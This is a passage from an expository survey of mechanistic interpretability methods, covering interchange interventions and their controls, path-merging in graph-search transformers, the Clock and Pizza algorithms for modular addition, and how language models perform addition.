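Second, they regard switching 4% of answers as a failure to find any structure, not as a misleading success. They point out that the logit measure can look impressive when almost nothing has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts often contribute to the same signal, so a part that consistently removes half of the logit difference is important even if it can't switch the answer alone.

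Thirdly, they object to the experiments on memorised facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can support only one candidate algorithm, "return the source's answer", and a direction trained that way probably won't work for other facts.

Wu and colleagues seem right about the facts experiment and about the need to report how often answers switch. But the objection still applies whenever a researcher relies on changes in logits, or on a patch that works only along a direction the search was free to choose. The two groups largely agree about the IOI task. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP.

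Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later treated dormant pathways as one case of a broader problem. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, they show that swaps often create activations unlike any the model normally produces. Suppose the normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They measured these departures in three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

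A departure is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it activates a normally inactive pathway, because this can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason or change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures by adding a penalty when training the alignment. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this did not lower the accuracy of the interventions. They consider the penalty a first step because it discourages harmless departures as well as harmful ones.

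### Controls

Any method that learns a subspace needs to be tested on held-out inputs. For the sum of three numbers, new pairs of familiar inputs are a weak test, so keeping some combinations of $a$ and $b$ out of training is better. Wu and colleagues report an IIA of around 85% for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, even when the test inputs differed substantially from the training inputs.

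A second control is to run the search on an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on random networks that compared pairs of objects no better than chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A large enough random network evidently contains directions that can be made to fit a candidate, so a good score in a wide layer is weak evidence for the candidate without this comparison. A trained network that does the task badly is another useful control. In the 2021 study of sentence relations, an older kind of network got 46% of test questions right, compared with 88% for BERT, and the logical candidates fitted it on far fewer examples than they fitted BERT.

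The researcher can also test a random variable by replacing $a+b$ with an arbitrary number $r(a,b)$ for each combination of $a$ and $b$, then training DAS to make the output $r(a',b')+c$ after a swap. The score on the training combinations shows how much the search can memorise. A high score should be impossible on new combinations, so it would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

Finally, a good candidate should predict the model's errors. Chan and colleagues note that if the proposed procedure is an imperfect rule of thumb, the model ought to be wrong wherever the rule is wrong. Suppose a candidate for two-digit addition ignores the carried 1, and so predicts that the model will answer 27 + 35 with 52. If the model makes such errors on the sums where the candidate predicts them, that is strong evidence for the candidate, because an algorithm that always adds correctly can't explain them.

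### Reading a partial score

Whether an IIA of 70% is good for a candidate depends first on what a useless location would score. In the experiments on IOI, many locations scored close to 0%, so 70% is a strong result. In the task with two pairs of objects, chance is 50%, so 70% is only two-fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score.

It also helps to know the highest realistic score. If the model often fails at the task, a candidate algorithm can't score 100% on unfiltered prompts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network to carry out a chosen algorithm. Running the same test on such a network shows roughly how high a correct candidate can score.

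A candidate may score 70% because it is right for some inputs and wrong for others. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, and the swap may fail if the candidate is wrong for either. If the candidate is right for 84% of inputs and a swap works only when it is right for both, the IIA is about $0.84^2$, or 71%. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues looked for a group of inputs for which the candidate was right. They tested all million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and searched for the largest set in which every swap worked in both directions. Pîslar and colleagues divide the inputs among several candidates, using each candidate only on inputs where it reaches a chosen IIA.

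A low score may also mean that the location holds only part of the variable. For the position of the repeated name in IOI, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of about 11% just before layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% just after the layer. No single head scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%. The signal is evidently spread over many heads and builds up across layers, so a low score for one head is not evidence against the candidate algorithm.

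The wrong answers can help decide between these explanations. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 6, 8) as the source, the candidate that adds $a$ and $b$ first predicts 13. If the network outputs 15 instead, and shows the same pattern on many similar pairs, it probably adds $b$ and $c$ first on those inputs. If it often gives the base's original answer, which is 6 here, the swap has had no effect on those pairs, and the model may be getting $a+b$ from somewhere else. Answers that match no combination of the inputs suggest the swap has disrupted the network, and the researcher should check how far the new activations are from normal ones before rejecting the candidate.

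## Two cases in small transformers: graph search and modular addition

Small transformers trained on a single task are useful for testing candidate algorithms because researchers control the training data and can examine every part of the model. Researchers studying graph search marked the important operations in a model and rebuilt an algorithm from them. Those studying modular addition compared two named algorithms that give the same answers but would produce different logits.

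### The graph-search task

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find paths in directed graphs, which consist of points (vertices) and one-way links between them (edges). Each prompt lists the edges in random order and gives a start vertex and a goal. The model must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

If the start has edges to B and X, and only B leads to the goal, the answer is B. The model can't determine this from the start alone, so it has to follow the branches. The lookahead of a problem is the number of steps the model has to search. Simple proofs have the same structure. Given the fact that Alice is a mammal and a list of rules such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded", the model would have to find the next step towards proving that Alice can shiver.

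The main model had the GPT-2 architecture but only six layers, with one attention head each. Every position could attend to every other, including later ones, because the edges came in random order. The graphs had up to 41 vertices. Ordinary random graphs made poor training data because most had a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a model trained on 883 million of them had low accuracy even at a lookahead of 5. Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a balanced set of graphs, with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20 and extra edges so that simple shortcuts would fail. A model trained on these was nearly perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

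That success narrows down the possible algorithms. A six-layer model that searched one step per layer could look only six steps ahead, or about twelve if it also searched backwards from the goal. To handle a lookahead of 20, the model needs either a faster method or a shortcut that balancing the graphs did not rule out.

### Rebuilding an algorithm from attention operations

The parts that Saparov and colleagues scored were single attention operations, in which a head copies information from one position (the source) to another (the target). Their method has five steps:

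1. Run the model on a prompt and save its activations, attention weights and logits.
2. In the last layer, take each attention weight at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Set it to zero, then separately raise it to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the answer's logit by more than 0.4, mark the operation as important.
3. Make the same changes in the earlier layers. Mark an operation as important if changing it lowers the logit by more than 0.4, or if it sufficiently alters the attention weight of an important operation in the last layer.
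4. Find out which features of the prompt each important operation depends on. To do this, replace one vertex's number with an unused number, or erase the information about one position, and check whether the source and target still match as strongly.
5. Rebuild the computation from the first layer upwards. At the start, each position contains only its own token and its own place in the prompt. An operation is explainable if its source and target already contain the features it depends on, and the target then contains all of those features. Discard any operation with no explainable route to the answer.

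The second step raises weights as well as removing them because some positions attended strongly to every position except the one that mattered. The fourth step is a form of activation patching, but it measures the change in how well two positions match, not the change in the output. It keeps the earlier layers' attention weights fixed, so a shift in their attention can't cause the change.

The method needs no candidate algorithm until the computation graph is complete, but it requires a lot of compute. The number of forward passes is proportional to the number of attention weights multiplied by the number of features to alter, and a six-layer model has 98,304 attention weights on a 128-token prompt.

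### The path-merging hypothesis

Saparov and colleagues proposed that the model uses an algorithm they call exponential path-merging. In this algorithm, each vertex's activations store the set of vertices reachable from it. At each layer, all the vertices simultaneously copy the set of a vertex at the far edge of their own set and combine the two sets.

The table shows the stored sets for the four-step path A → B → C → D → E if every merge is as large as possible.

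| Vertex | At first | After one merge | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| B | B | B, C | B, C, D | B, C, D, E |
| C | C | C, D | C, D, E | C, D, E |
| D | D | D, E | D, E | D, E |
| E | E | E | E | E |

In the third merge, A copies from C, which already stores a route to E. The distance covered from A is 1 step after one merge, 2 after two, and 4 after three, and it would be 32 after six. If A also has an edge to a dead end X, the model can choose B because only B's set contains the goal. The model could just as well store the sets backwards, recording for each vertex which others lead to it.

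A merge is maximal if it combines the largest sets available at that layer. If A copied from B instead of C in the third merge, it would gain only D and reach three steps ahead, so the merge would not be maximal.

### Testing for path-merging

Saparov and colleagues applied their method to 2,000 held-out graphs, 100 for each lookahead. They set the threshold to 0.4 and the sensitivity parameters to 20 for the third step and 10 for the fourth; a higher value makes the method count smaller changes. They then sorted the operations in each computation graph into path-merges and copies from vertices connected to the start or the goal, and discarded the rest. They counted a prompt as explained if an unbroken chain of path-merges led from every vertex on the correct path to the final position.

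By this standard, path-merging explained almost all the prompts for the trained models, and the method did not find it in an untrained model. The share of merges that were maximal was "notably less than 1". Saparov and colleagues point out that the model did not need to learn maximal merges because it had more layers than necessary.

This fits the behaviour of another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, which also succeeded at 13 and 14 but not beyond. Maximal merges that cover 12 steps also cover 16, so a model that always made them should have succeeded at 15 and 16 too.

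The evidence that the model merges paths is therefore good, but the evidence that it does nothing else is much weaker. A prompt counts as explained if the right chain is present, however many other important operations the researchers discarded. Those operations might be harmless, or they might carry out a shortcut that gives the right answer without the chain. It would help to run the model with only the path-merges working, and to report how much of the answer's logit depends on the discarded operations. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that on some graphs the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path-merging.

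The untrained control shows that the method doesn't find path-merging everywhere, but not that it could distinguish path-merging from another algorithm that a trained model might use. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a model that finds shortest paths using distances between learned vectors for the edges. It also cites a six-layer transformer that works through binary trees by repeating a step at each layer. A model known to search step by step would be a harder control.

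An interchange intervention would test the stored sets more directly. A researcher could replace the activations at C with those from a graph where C leads to F instead of E. If the model uses the set at C, it should now choose a route through C when the goal is F.

### Shortcuts in a related task

The worry about shortcuts is realistic, as Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers to report which vertices in a graph are connected, this time with two-way edges. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs with 20 vertices, but on graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, they got almost none entirely right.

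To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer whose layers append their outputs to the residual stream instead of adding them. If $A$ is the matrix of edges, with each vertex also linked to itself, a nonzero entry in $A^k$ means that the two corresponding vertices are at most $k$ steps apart. Each layer can combine three copies of what it receives, so $A$ becomes $A^3$ after one layer and $A^9$ after two. A model with $L$ layers can therefore handle distances of at most $3^L$. Two layers are enough for the chains, whose ends are nine steps apart, so the model did not fail for lack of capacity.

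Ye and colleagues proved that, under a symmetry condition that their trained models approximately met, the weights split into two components. One computes powers of $A$, which is a correct algorithm. The other is a shortcut that ignores routes through the graph and predicts a connection when both vertices have many edges. Training graphs whose distances are within the model's capacity strengthen the algorithm, while too many graphs beyond that capacity strengthen the shortcut. When they removed the graphs beyond capacity from training, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the algorithm.

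This shows that an algorithm and a heuristic can coexist in the same weights. It doesn't show that Saparov's models used a shortcut, since their balanced graphs were designed to prevent that.

### The 2024 conclusions about scale

Saparov and colleagues also found that their small transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and that making the models larger didn't help. They concluded that future transformers would not learn to search with standard training. These experiments show what certain training setups achieved in 2024, but they don't establish a limit on current models.

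Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen examples and apply it to unseen graphs. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up, and the model writes out each vertex it visits. They also proved that a transformer with $k \ge 3$ layers can look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before each move, so the $2^{k-3}$ term doubles with each added layer. This doubling resembles path-merging, but a proof that a transformer can compute something this way isn't evidence that a particular trained one does.

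### The Clock algorithm

Modular addition returns the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$. With $p=12$, it works like the hours on a clock, so $8+6=2$. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer appeared to perform modular addition by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and found an alternative. Their networks used $p=59$.

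The Clock algorithm has three steps:

1. Place each number on a circle, at $\mathbf{E}_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets the spacing. With $p=12$ and $k=1$, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ a logit that depends on how close it is to that direction. The number 2 is at exactly 60° and gets a logit of 1. The numbers 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

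The network has no angles to add, only coordinates, so the second step requires multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

For 8 and 6, this is $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$, which is the cosine of 60°. Attention can do this kind of multiplication because it multiplies what it copies by weights that also depend on the input.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention weights, so its attention could only add its inputs together. The model still learned the task, and they found that it used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

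The points for 8 and 6 are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0), so their midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction of 210°. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is in the opposite direction, at 30°. Both pairs add to 2 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every possible sum has its own line, and the region nearest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

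To do so, it has to treat 30° and 210° as equivalent. It can do this by doubling the angle, since doubling either one gives the direction of 60°, where 2 lies. The network can double the angle without multiplying the two inputs by using the approximation $\cos 2t \approx |\cos t| - |\sin t|$. Absolute values are easy to compute with ReLU neurons, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

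The resulting logits are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The additional factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which makes the Pizza algorithm's answer less certain when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. All the pairs in this table add up to 2 modulo 12.

| Pair | Clock's logit for 2 | Pizza's logit for 2 |
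|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 8 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 and 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 4 and 10 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 1 and 7, whose sum is 8, and of 2 and 8, whose sum is 10. A network with only this circle couldn't distinguish these pairs. With $p=59$, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are.

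Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers far apart on one are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed for particular values of $a-b$, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The Clock network still scored 100% when reduced to the same number of dimensions.

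### Telling the two apart

Both networks answered correctly, so Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the formulas into measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the logit for $c$ with respect to the points $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$, then

$$s_g = \text{average of } \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

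The average runs over many choices of $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the fraction is 1 when the two gradients point the same way. The Pizza algorithm depends only on $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$, so moving either input has the same effect, and $s_g$ is 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one input depends on the position of the other, so the gradients generally differ.

Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. It is the average standard deviation of that logit over input pairs $(a, b)$ with the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on $a-b$, as in the Pizza formula, it doesn't vary among pairs with the same difference, and the result is 0. If the logit doesn't depend on $a-b$, the result is close to 1.

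| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network matches Pizza on both measurements, and the other network matches Clock. After reducing the constant-attention network to one circle, Zhong and colleagues also checked how well each formula fitted its logits. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock algorithm might have considered 75% a fairly good fit.

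To find out what decides between the algorithms, they trained many networks with attention between these two extremes. If $M$ is the matrix of learned attention weights, $J$ is a matrix of ones and $r$ is the attention rate, then each head used

$$M' = rM + (1-r)J$$

Networks with a low attention rate mostly learned Pizza, and those with a high rate mostly learned Clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of attention, which can multiply, and the linear layers, which benefit more from added width. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, possibly using Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

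### Are they one algorithm?

Since 2025, some researchers have argued that the two algorithms are the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, to add 8 and 6 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4. The remainder is 2 in both cases. From 0 to 11, the numbers with remainder 2 modulo 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those with remainder 2 modulo 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2.

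An exact version is impossible for 59 because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found an approximate version, in which each neuron is active for a range of answers close together on its own circle. The contributions of neurons from several circles add up to give the right answer the highest logit. The number of circles needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with $p$. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) similarly describes the computation in two-layer networks as majority voting among frequencies.

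This unifies the algorithms at a fairly high level, where Clock and Pizza count as two implementations of the same plan. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits below that level can be very different, just as two programs for breadth-first search can store their data differently.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the Clock representation doesn't arise in practice. They modelled a first-layer neuron's input as

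$$\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \psi)$$

If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are equal in every neuron with a given frequency, those neurons together encode only $\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b$, which is twice the Pizza algorithm's midpoint. If $\phi$ and $\psi$ are independent, the neurons together encode $a$ and $b$ separately. The neurons don't receive the Clock algorithm's finished sum of angles in either case.

They then re-examined Zhong's original Clock and Pizza networks. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the groups of neurons they plotted, and the midpoints formed the filled disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They also trained 703 networks of each type. With either kind of attention, neurons tended to be most active when $a$ was close to $b$, as equal values of $\phi$ and $\psi$ would produce.

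However, some of their own results count against the claim that the two kinds of network are the same. They compared the networks' scores on Zhong's measurements using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions. Between networks with constant and learned attention, the difference was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Neither measurement always separated the two kinds, but 0.78 is hard to dismiss. In the learned-attention networks, they also found a few neurons with a term that depends on the sum of the angles, which means attention was doing some of the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires.

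Later researchers still distinguish Clock from Pizza. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, describes them as alternatives while noting the work that unifies them. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, checked which algorithm their networks used for addition modulo 31. On artificial logits, the terms of each formula explained 81% of the variance produced by the other, so a good fit alone couldn't distinguish the two algorithms. They could be distinguished by distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in the networks used for the main comparison, well inside the Clock range.

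Those networks had no attention; they received the two numbers side by side and processed them with ordinary ReLU layers. Clock-like logits therefore don't require attention, and they don't show that a network adds angles in the way Zhong and colleagues described. Distance irrelevance is a pattern in the output, and evidently more than one internal computation can produce it.

The networks seem to share a general plan but not always the same intermediate variables. An interchange intervention could test the difference on a single circle. The base input could be 1 and 1 and the source input 4 and 10, since both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12. If the activations after attention hold the Clock algorithm's finished sum, replacing the base's activations with the source's should change nothing. If they hold the Pizza algorithm's midpoint, the replacement should reduce this circle's contribution to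 the right answer from 1 to 0.

### Two ways of reaching an algorithm

In the graph-search study, the researchers mostly located the computation first and then identified the algorithm, although they needed a hypothesis to decide which operations to count as path-merges. The study of modular addition is closer to the reverse order. It started with one candidate algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues found the second because the first did not fit.

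Naming rival algorithms made the evidence about modular addition more informative, because each measurement could favour one algorithm over the other. A similar test for graph search would look for a place in the model where path-merging and step-by-step search predict different activations.

But comparing candidate algorithms covers only the networks that fit one of them. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. They left the rest out of the main comparison. In some of the excluded networks, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and nobody had a candidate algorithm for these networks. Rebuilding the computation from important operations, as in the graph-search study, might suggest one.

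Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare networks without naming an algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the variants' activations resemble the other network's as much as they resemble the original's. This gives a score from 0 to 1. They tested the method on transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. A graded score like this may suit Clock and Pizza better than a choice between "same" and "different".

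## A case in language models: how they add numbers

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, and since 2024 several groups have studied how they do it. The groups mostly agree that the addition happens in the middle and later MLP layers, at the last token of the prompt. They disagree on the algorithm, which they have described as a large collection of rules of thumb, a rotation of angles, or two calculations that run side by side. In these experiments, the models, which date from 2021 to 2024, answered in one step without writing out any working.

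### Finding the place

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-J. They used four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those that the model answered correctly. For each operation, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it.

They patched each attention head and MLP layer, at each position, with its activation from a random contrast prompt such as "21 + 17 =". If $r$ is the right answer and $r'$ is the answer to the contrast prompt, the importance score is

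$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)} + \frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')}\right] - 1$$

where $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ is the same probability afterwards. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.05. The two fractions are 2 and 5, so the score is half of 7, minus 1, or 2.5. Most of it comes from the small rise in 38, because the formula measures relative changes.

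The MLP layers mattered more than the attention heads. The first MLP layer had an effect at the positions of the numbers and the operator, and the middle and late MLP layers had strong effects at the final position. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied information from one earlier position to the final position.

The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average activations. They measured performance by dividing the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, so this score doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of the sums right. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has the highest logit, 20, performance is 0.95 even though the model gives the wrong answer.

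Since a random contrast prompt changes both numbers, these scores can't distinguish parts that carry the inputs from parts that carry the answer. A probe gave a rough indication of where the answer is represented, since it could decode the answer accurately only at the final position, from about layer 16 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore looked for the algorithm in the neurons of the last 16 MLP layers.

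### A bag of heuristics

They patched these neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

Next, they plotted how active each important neuron was for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it therefore slightly raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong answers. Other neurons responded to a property of one number, such as whether the first is even. These often passed information to later layers instead of promoting particular answers.

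Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics. To label a neuron, they compared the prompts that activated it most with the prompts that fit a given pattern, and accepted the label if the overlap exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic. This figure is hard to judge by itself because the researchers listed the patterns after looking at the neurons, and a longer list would have matched more of them.

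Two knockout experiments are better evidence. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons with a given label. They expected that switching off neurons labelled "the first number is even", for example, would reduce accuracy more on "226 − 68 =" than on "227 − 68 =". Accuracy on prompts that fitted the label fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it generally fell less on other prompts. In the second experiment, they worked out which heuristics should apply to each prompt and switched off the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose labels did not apply.

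The researchers also found that the heuristic neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on prompts the model got wrong than on prompts it got right. A shortage of heuristics did not explain the failures, since the failed prompts had more applicable heuristic neurons on average.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" whose small contributions add up, rather than a single coherent algorithm or a memorised list of answers. The knockouts show that the neurons matter, and matter most for the expected prompts, but not that the neurons are unrelated to one another. In a network that added by rotating angles, switching off the neurons most active at one angle would also do the most damage to sums at that angle. The result is therefore compatible with an algorithm that many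 neurons carry out together.

In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of heuristics built up gradually during training. The researchers examined saved copies of the model from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero, so they found no sign of a separate early mechanism, such as a proper algorithm learned before the heuristics.

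### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and did their most detailed work on GPT-J. They proposed that the activation vector at the position of a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

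where $C$ is a matrix that they fitted to the activations. The first entry places the number on a line. Each period $T$ places it on a circle that repeats every $T$ numbers. For example, 27 is at 252° on the circle with period 10, the same place as 7, 17 and 37. On the circle with period 100, it is at about 97°, close to 26 and 28. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, and the researchers use the word for the version with four circles too.

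To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on one sum, $a'+b$, and replaced the activation at the position of $a'$ with the helix's approximation of the activation for $a$. If the helix preserves the information GPT-J needs for the sum, the logit of $a+b$ should rise. They compared the helix with other approximations, including one built from the nine directions along which the activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The table shows the rise in the right answer's logit at the best layer for three tasks.

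| Replacement | $a+b$ | $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | $a \times 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real activation for $a$ | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| PCA | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real activation and did better than PCA with the same number of directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. PCA did better for division and multiplication, which suggests that models also represent numbers in ways the helix leaves out.

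Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own positions.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into the logits of the answer.

Several measurements support the division between the last two steps. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for $a+b$ describes the MLP outputs better and better, and these outputs affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, more of each layer's effect goes directly to the logits. At the same point, the inputs to individual neurons change from depending mainly on $a$ and $b$ to depending mainly on $a+b$.

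Patching every neuron in GPT-J would have taken too long, so the researchers used attribution patching to choose 4,587 of them, about 1%. With all the other neurons fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the input to each chosen neuron with a formula made of linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

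"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that the models use the Clock algorithm, which adds two numbers by adding their angles on a circle. The algorithm's distinctive step is multiplying coordinates to add the angles, and the paper acknowledges that it could not isolate this step. Its experiments support the claim that the models represent the inputs and the sum on circles. The Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers, also starts from circles and gives the right answer the highest logit. The evidence therefore favours a circular procedure over one that uses only a number line, but it does not favour Clock over every other circular procedure. The helix for $a+b$ had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

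### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They interpreted each feature by plotting its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that depends on the total appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a grid.

The graph had two main paths. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 fed into a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 fed into a "lookup-table feature", which was active for that pair of last digits and promoted sums ending in 5. The model needs both results because many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5, but only 95 ends in 5 and is within five of 92.

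This procedure has no carrying step. An estimate accurate to within five supplies the tens digit, so the model does not have to record that 6 and 9 add to more than 10. If other models work the same way, that would explain why Mueller and colleagues had so little success finding a variable for the carried 1.

The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the path for the last digit weakened while the path for rough size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 with high confidence, which is what the two paths would produce if the last digits were 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, not the 92 that last digits of 6 and 6 would produce. The experiments therefore support the existence of two separable paths more strongly than any exact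 account of what happens inside each one.

There is a mathematical reason to expect lookup features. Suppose that the input to a feature is the sum of one contribution from $a$ and one from $b$, so that $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A layer that adds a contribution from each number, and activates a feature when the total is positive, can't compute an exact sum feature in one step from separate features of the two numbers. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1+3 and 2+4 are made from the same four contributions, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature is therefore also active for 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A feature for a single pair of last digits, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, avoids this problem, and later features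 can combine many such pairs.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

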